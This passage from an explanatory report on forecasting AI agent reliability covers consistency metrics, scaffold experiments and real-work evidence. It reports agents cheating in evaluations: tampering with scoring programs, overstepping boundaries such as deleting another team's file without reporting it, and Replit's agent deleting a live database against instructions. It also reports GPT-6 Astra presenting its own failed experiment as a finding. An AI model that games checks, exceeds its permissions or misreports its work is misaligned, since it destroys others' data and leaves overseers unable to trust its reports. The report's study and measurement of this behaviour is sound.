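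Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, tested agents on three other benchmarks, covering software repair, data transformation and function calling. They too reworded instructions, but also made larger changes to the tasks. In one version of SWE-bench, the agent had to retrieve the problem report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. In another, a script renamed variables and functions throughout the code.

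They found that agents that withstood rewording were often brittle when the structure of the task changed. This is almost the opposite of the pattern on τ-bench and GAIA, where agents handled changes to their environment well and differed most in their response to rewording, probably because the changes in the earlier study were mild. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice, such as new versions of a company's software. A company therefore can't use a robustness score near 1 to predict whether its agent will still work after a database upgrade.

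The paper also links its metrics to real failures, including one in July 2025 when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told not to make such changes. The researchers argue that tests like theirs would have warned of these failures. But they matched the metrics to the incidents after they happened and did not test the systems involved, so nobody yet knows how well these scores predict accidents.

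### Whether this conflicts with METR's trend

METR found that agents' 80% time horizons are much shorter than their 50% horizons but grow at a similar rate. This seems to contradict the claim that reliability lags, since 80% success is a stricter standard than 50%.

Both findings can be true because the 80% horizon is still based on an average success rate, only on shorter tasks. If an agent's 50% horizon doubles from four hours to eight and its 80% horizon doubles from one hour to two, its failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from 20% to 11% on METR's curve. The 80% horizon doesn't show whether the agent always fails on the same tasks, whether it warns anyone about its failures, or how much damage they do.

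The failure rate people see also depends on which tasks they delegate. If a company keeps giving its agents one-hour tasks, it will see failures become rarer with each generation. But if it moves to two-hour tasks once agents can do 80% of them, its failure rate returns to 20%, and its staff have as many failures to catch as before, even though the agents are improving quickly. Much the same happens with benchmarks when testers replace solved tasks with harder ones.

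The two findings can't diverge forever on the same tasks. If an agent's average success rate reaches 99%, its pass^8 must be at least 92%, however its failures are distributed across tasks. If METR's trend continues, agents will therefore eventually be consistent on any fixed set of tasks of the kind it measures, though they may not recognize their remaining mistakes. A direct test would run successive generations of models repeatedly on the same tasks and report pass^k for each task length.

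### Agents that take shortcuts

None of the twelve metrics directly measures whether an agent did the work honestly. An agent that finds the answer key on every run would be accurate and consistent, and any high confidence it reported would be justified. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests for cheating, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company has tested 20 models and keeps the tasks private.

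Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and then finished without filing a report.

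The cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash is less capable than the leading models, so this range alone doesn't show that equally capable models differ in dependability. A fairer comparison is between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the difference could partly be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

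Google's Gemini 4 models provide stronger evidence. They are also recent, but their rates run from 8.0% to 19.5%, while the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Differences that follow the developer this closely suggest that training choices matter, not just general ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 earlier models chances to skip checks, infer answers from stray data or alter the functions that grade their work. These models also differed, and at least one never took such a shortcut.

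Even a low rate of cheating can matter over many runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 55%. Real rates could be higher or lower, since everyday work may offer fewer or different opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in its relations with the companies it ranks.

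Cheating rates can also change quickly between releases. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Forecasters can therefore infer little about how often the next model will cheat from how capable it will be, and companies have to test each new version they adopt.

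## Experiments that separate the scaffold from the model

When a company upgrades its agent, the model and the scaffold often change together, so either one could have produced a better score. Forecasters need to know which one did, because a gain from the scaffold shouldn't be counted as part of the trend in models. The revised scaffold might have improved last year's model too, and it may not help next year's.

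Suppose testers run an old and a new model in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold, with these success rates:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 65% | 70% |

A leaderboard that lists only the old model in the simple scaffold and the new model in the elaborate one shows a gain of 30 points. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 25 of those points and the scaffold for 5. If we change the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for 20 and the model for 10. Neither split is more correct. They differ because the elaborate scaffold adds 20 points to the old model's score but only 5 to the new model's, a dependence statisticians call an interaction.

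Testers can fix the model and vary the scaffold, which fills in one row of the table and shows how much a scaffold helps that model. They can also fix the scaffold and vary the model, which fills in one column and shows how fast models improve when the software around them stays the same. They need the whole table to see whether scaffolds help less as models get better.

### Early agents and gains without retraining

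Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used both designs on a very small scale in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and changing strategy when a strategy failed. They built four simple agents and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to obtain a consenting student's university login with a phishing email.

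The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs. GPT-4 completed two tasks in a scaffold that only let it run commands and record its reasoning, and four in one that also let it browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself. A pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task in nearly the same richer scaffold. Both the scaffold and the later training seemed to help, though with one run per task the differences could easily be luck. Both of the extra tasks GPT-4 completed in the richer scaffold involved reading web pages, and the researchers had developed the browsing tool on all or part of one of them.

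The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to survive on their own, but warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Larger models, further training or better scaffolds could each change the result. Many failures came from agents inventing a result or repeating a command that had already failed, and the researchers thought small changes to the scaffold might fix some of these.

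Davidson and colleagues tried to put such improvements on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For each of a range of published techniques, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers, they estimated how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If developers quadruple training computation every year, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. The estimates came from other people's results on the tasks each technique suited. Forecasters also can't simply multiply the estimates together, because two techniques may fix the same failures.

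In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, greatly improved GPT-4o's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without retraining the model. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles when it answered directly. Greenblatt had it write roughly 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had GPT-4o revise some of the most promising failures. He then chose the answer by a vote among the outputs of the programs that reproduced every example.

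This method solved 50% of a public set of puzzles. When ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested it on an unpublished set, it solved 43%. GPT-4o still had to write a correct program at least once in thousands of attempts. Greenblatt could use the example pairs to identify a correct program automatically, so he could benefit from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

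### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons in two scaffolds of its own. Some people doubt the results because much more engineering work has gone into Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR reported a comparison in February 2026.

METR's ReAct scaffold is the basic agent loop. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex uses a loop much like ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan. Both products come with far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

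METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It estimated the uncertainty in each comparison by resampling, as it does for a single time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect by chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so GPT-5 probably did slightly worse in Codex, though neither difference was statistically significant.

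To check whether the products needed more tokens, METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR also acknowledged that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might do better in Codex, though it doubted that the horizon would more than double. At the pace METR measured in January 2026, a doubling takes about four months, so a difference of that size could matter in a one-year forecast, though it would be too small to matter in a five-year one.

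The transcripts suggest one reason why the products didn't win. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code judged its solution poor at the last step of its plan and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and correct them along the way, while METR's agents work alone. METR's result is therefore weak evidence of how much Claude Code helps a programmer who is watching it.

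It also doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because METR's own scaffolds were already adequate. *FromPitch2Board* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a simulated football club, used a weaker baseline that carried no state between calls. Claude Code, Codex and a third scaffold, Pi, beat it by 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations on average. The two models tested differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations in any scaffold.

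### Two setups for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how far a model's score can fall when a scaffold discards something the model needs. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with people.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the Standard setup, every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first row below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the others:

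| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting ARC Prize tested. In the Standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, with the highest score at the highest reasoning setting. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the Standard setup.

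OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

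According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT and Codex use those settings, so a test without them doesn't represent its products. OpenAI has the better argument for forecasting what agents will do for customers. The Standard setup is more useful for comparing developers, and it changes their order, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

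Mixing the two setups can badly distort a trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for basing its GPT-6 Astra launch claims on the 99.9% score. That score is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. If the Standard setup stayed the same between the two tests, the new model accounts for 55 of those points and the adapter for the other 37.

### Whether models absorb what scaffolds add

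Some people expect scaffold gains to fade because developers train later models to do what the scaffold did. This has already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which users of early models had to ask for to get better answers and which reasoning models now do without being told. If later models also learn to plan and check their work without a scaffold, a forecaster can mostly ignore today's scaffolds when predicting models two generations ahead.

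The best evidence for this comes from coding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, a far more elaborate scaffold, reached only 77.6% with Opus 4.5. The survey also found that results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

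But SWE-agent and PatchPilot, the lowest and highest scorers in the older range, don't appear in the newer one. OpenHands and an improved SWE-agent appear in both. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved SWE-agent scored 49.0% and OpenHands scored no more than PatchPilot's 53.6%, so OpenHands led by at most 4.6 points. With the Opus models, it led by 4.4 points. Most of the apparent narrowing could therefore have happened because people stopped testing the weakest scaffolds on new models.

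*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed 134 submissions to the same benchmark. The gap between the best and worst results was typically 15.6 points when different scaffolds used the same model, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold used different models. One case in the paper looks like absorption. AI/Run, a scaffold from the software company EPAM, solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both used Claude Sonnet 4.

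The 95-task lead is an average over three AI/Run submissions from different dates, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks with the same model. The lead over SWE-agent therefore ranged from 30 to 146 tasks, and whether it shrank with the newer model depends on which submission is compared. In some other pairs, one scaffold beat the other with Claude but lost to it with GPT-4o, so forecasters can't remove a scaffold's effect by subtracting a fixed bonus. The teams also chose what to submit, so these comparisons aren't controlled experiments.

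A scaffold also has little left to add when a model already solves most of a benchmark, so a shrinking gain on easy tasks is weak evidence of absorption. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison on easier and harder questions from GAIA, the test of general assistants. He used ReAct, a scaffold that plans first and then acts, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. He predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold for each Claude model, in percentage points, leaving out runs affected by a software fault:

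| Model, weakest first | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Perhaps a scaffold stops helping models on tasks they have nearly mastered but still helps on tasks at the edge of their ability. If so, the gain moves to harder tasks as models improve, rather than disappearing. The scaffold also matters for reliability, since on the harder questions agents in the two structured scaffolds recovered from a tool error and answered correctly 57% and 51% of the time, compared with 38% in ReAct.

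Starace's result has some weaknesses as evidence about model generations. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are different sizes, not successors to one another. ReAct had a different set of web tools, which may explain part of why it scored lower. If the faulty runs count as failures, the gap for Opus on harder questions drops from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, had a gap of only 6 points.

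ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence that the benefit of scaffolds doesn't fade as models improve. Retained reasoning and summaries raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, and the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's by 37. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points, the most possible from a starting score of 70.3%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so they may be learning to rely on it. Training can then increase the benefit of a matching scaffold with each generation.

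### What a scaffold gain predicts

Later models sometimes match a scaffolded model's score with little or no scaffolding, but the next model doesn't necessarily do so. OpenAI's o1-preview came out three months after Greenblatt's experiment and scored about 18% on the unpublished ARC puzzles, well below his 43%. In December 2024, o3 reached 76%, after training on public puzzles of the same type. In coding, the best scaffold in Liu and colleagues' data took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63.4%. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than that, and Opus 4.5 scored higher. In both cases, a forecaster who expected the next model to match the old one's best score would have been too early, though two cases can't establish a typical delay.

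A gain is more likely to last when the scaffold supplies something that training can't put into a model, such as the current contents of a database, a place to run code, or a record of last week's work, because a better model will still need these. The scaffold also affects whether a model uses abilities it already has. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers, found that Opus 4.5 read images visually 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in a scaffold built for the benchmark. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold, so choosing the right scaffold for each task would have given a perfect score, though a company could not have known in advance which one to choose.

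*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves while its overall score stays about the same. A company that has learned which jobs it can rely on its agent to do safely may therefore have to test them again after a scaffold update, even if the model is the same.

Other gains appear only on the benchmark being used. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench shows the agent worked examples, some of which overlap with the benchmark's own tasks, according to a finding cited in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on shared software, discovered the leak by searching its logs automatically and threw out the results. A less obvious case is a scaffold tuned to one benchmark. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that its scaffold raised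 Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. Testers can check whether such a gain is general by running the same scaffold, unchanged, on a different benchmark.

These possibilities lead to quite different forecasts. Suppose today's model succeeds on 50% of tasks in a plain scaffold and 70% in the best one, and a forecaster expects the next model to reach 70% in the plain scaffold. If the next model does by itself everything the best scaffold added, its best score will also be 70%. If the scaffold still multiplies the odds of success by 2.33, as it does today, the best score will be about 84%, with roughly half as many failures. If the gain came from tuning to the benchmark, the published score may be 84% while a company sees 70% on similar tasks of its own. Once the new model is out, anyone with access can narrow down the possibilities by running it in both scaffolds, on the benchmark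 and on tasks the scaffold's builders have never seen.

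## How agents perform in real work

Real work, unlike a benchmark, has no fixed set of tasks and no answer key. People choose what to hand to an agent, and a colleague or customer decides whether the result is good enough. Researchers have looked for evidence in companies' records of their own agents, grades from experts, and randomized trials of how fast people work with AI. Most of this evidence shows agents doing worse than their benchmark scores suggest, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured.

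### Records from inside AI companies

A November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
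| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to an earlier report of the same name, from September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify delegated tasks from the months up to July as successes or failures. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. The November time bands are also based on estimates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). None of these figures come from timed tasks with known answers. If the classifier accepts work that a researcher later throws away, the success rates are too high.

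In the September analysis, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 70 out of 100 tasks and classifies 46% of those as successes. The success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

The rate at which agents succeed without anyone stepping in is a better guide to reliability than a rate that includes successes with human help. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting them would have more than doubled the unaided rate. A researcher who checks on an agent every half hour therefore gets much more out of it than one who leaves it alone overnight.

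Success rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

This variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though agents haven't improved. A shift like this may have happened, since OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August, measured by the amount of text agents produced.

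Researchers are also delegating more work to agents. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computation a day on agents in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's public prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. With an increase this large, researchers are probably also giving agents different jobs than before.

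The bias can also make an agent's success rate rise less than its ability, because researchers who come to trust it with simple four-hour tasks may start giving it difficult ones. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could largely settle how much the agents improved by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

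Google has published internal task data in the model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses both companies' data to estimate an 80% horizon for each, and his ratios imply about 9 minutes for Google and about 12 for OpenAI. The figures are similar even though the companies have different models and records, which makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's classifier explains its result.

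Anthropic reports that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index behind this figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures the share of work Claude takes on, and that share can rise without agents failing less often, so it isn't comparable to a measure of reliability.

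### Work graded by experts

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI employees graded agents on Epoch's own work. The tasks fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The employees used the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard.

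A score of 65% still means someone has to find and fix the remaining faults, some of which were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

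Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues saw the same weakness when models had to design new evaluations for METR.

An acceptable result has to meet every criterion, so faults compound as they do across the steps of a long task, and agents could become useful quite suddenly. With ten independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 65% of the time produces acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Hong and colleagues warn that models may have met the easier criteria first, so the rest would take longer than this calculation implies.

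Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score, so a forecaster who tracks that average will underestimate progress unless someone keeps scoring the old tasks.

Software allows a more direct comparison, because people can review the same code that automatic tests score. In 2025 METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to add to the project without changes. The code typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. In 2026 METR asked project maintainers to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed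 the benchmark's tests.

If that proportion held for a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would merge about 40% of its solutions. But the agents in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code. Maintainers also reject some human-written code, and a rejected solution can still be valuable if a programmer can fix it in ten minutes. The finding matters most for unattended agents, since nobody is there to fix their code.

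The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it in 2025 from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cited scores of 2.5% for the best agent and 1.7% for GPT-5. The reader added that 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

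Those scores date from the index's launch in October 2025, so they can serve as the starting point for a trend but don't measure current models. They are also a poor basis for extrapolation because they represent so few projects. A score of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, and GPT-5's score is four. An agent that checked whether its files opened and contained everything the client had asked for might avoid many of the incomplete deliveries. Mediocre design or editing is harder to fix because no program can detect it.

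### Trials that measure people's speed

Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how long people spend instructing it and checking its work, which a grade for its output doesn't measure. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task alone, or 20 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the programmer does the task by hand. The average time is 50 minutes if the agent succeeds half the time and 65 minutes if it succeeds a quarter of the time. In this example, the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than a third of the time.

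In a randomized trial, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

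METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the ten returning programmers, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI.

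For example, if AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, the true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial measures only 7%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to submit tedious tasks. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

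The refusals suggest that some programmers think AI saves them a lot of time. One avoided submitting tasks they expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. But the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge such savings. That is also a reason for caution about a METR survey in which 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR itself sees reasons to doubt an effect of that size.

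People also change what they work on once they have agents, which METR calls task substitution. A researcher might have an agent build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the chart was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, nobody would have made it without AI, so the gain is one hour even though the work went ten times faster. Measures of time saved on old tasks, time saved on new tasks, and added value can therefore differ widely.

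METR tried to avoid the selection problem in a November 2026 pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants worked on the same problem, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times.

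Nobody in the pilot could withhold a task or had to work without AI, which removes the worst faults of the February data. But the result is narrower. Running time is easy to measure and to improve by trial and error, so the pilot tested the kind of work agents already do best. It also compared two models only with each other, not with working by hand. Still, the two models were released only about four months apart. If a similar difference appeared on several tasks with less obvious goals, it would be strong evidence that better models are making people faster at real research.

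### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data

The writer Ramez Naam drew the most pessimistic conclusion from the company records. Naam argues that horizons based on benchmarks are far longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own work, and that the gap is growing. He compares 80% horizons. For each company's model, he converts its ECI score into an estimated METR horizon, then divides that by the horizon from the company's internal data. He does the same with two other benchmark-based figures:

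| Benchmark-based figure | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives the internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Multiplying back gives estimates of between six and seven hours for the companies' own models.

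OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 46% at the middle of the two-to-four-hour band and 35% at the middle of the next band, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore plausible, but the check is weak because the curve extends far beyond the data. If success in the longer band were two percentage points higher or lower, the 80% horizon would be anywhere from 9 to 24 minutes.

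METR's November measurements can be used to check the benchmark horizons in this comparison. METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. If their success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours. Naam's estimate of six to seven hours for the companies' own models is a little high but reasonable. The comparison requires 80% horizons, and if the 26.7 hours for the frontier is one, it is more than five times too long. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore deserve much less weight than 33 and 41.

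The ratio also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. At 80%, the ratio is about 18. It grows because success falls more slowly with task length in OpenAI's data than in METR's. Agents in OpenAI's data therefore fail a surprising number of short tasks, and something other than length must be causing many of those failures.

Even if the ratio is correct, it compares different kinds of hours. METR times people who are new to a task. In its 2025 paper on time horizons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a few issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's systems, 12 minutes of that person's work could take a newcomer 1 to 3.5 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. This correction is probably too large,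 because METR writes its benchmark tasks to need little background. But a difference in familiarity could easily account for a factor of two or three.

### Three replies to Naam

One of three objections in Naam's addendum is that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert into a horizon. Using METR's measured 80% horizon of 5 hours instead of the converted figure lowers OpenAI's ratio from 33 to 25. A poor conversion can explain most of the excess in the frontier ratios, but only a small part of the gap for the companies' own models.

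Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' records don't show what the best agents can do. There is some evidence that Anthropic is progressing unusually fast. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on benchmarks of well-specified tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speedup. But outsiders can't examine the case properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

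Even if Anthropic has a large lead, that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's model with the same company's records. The lead could at most help explain the frontier ratios. Naam's complaint that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's is fair, because such data would show whether Anthropic has the same gap.

The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. METR removes tasks with faulty instructions or scoring, but researchers don't screen the tasks they delegate in this way. They may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a system it has no permission to open. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon of any length.

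If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap. It would also explain why agents fail so many short tasks. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks, so 15% is only an illustration. The researchers who set the tasks could estimate the share by reading a few hundred failed sessions.

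Accounting for impossible tasks and unfamiliar testers could reduce the gap from 33 to less than 10. This helps someone who wants to know whether METR has measured agents' abilities correctly, but it helps a manager much less, because a manager also has to deal with impossible tasks and needs an agent that recognizes and reports them. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch suggests that agents don't yet do this reliably.

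### Whether the gap is constant or widening

If the gap is constant, a forecaster can add a fixed delay to the benchmark trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about a year and a half at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap is widening, no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

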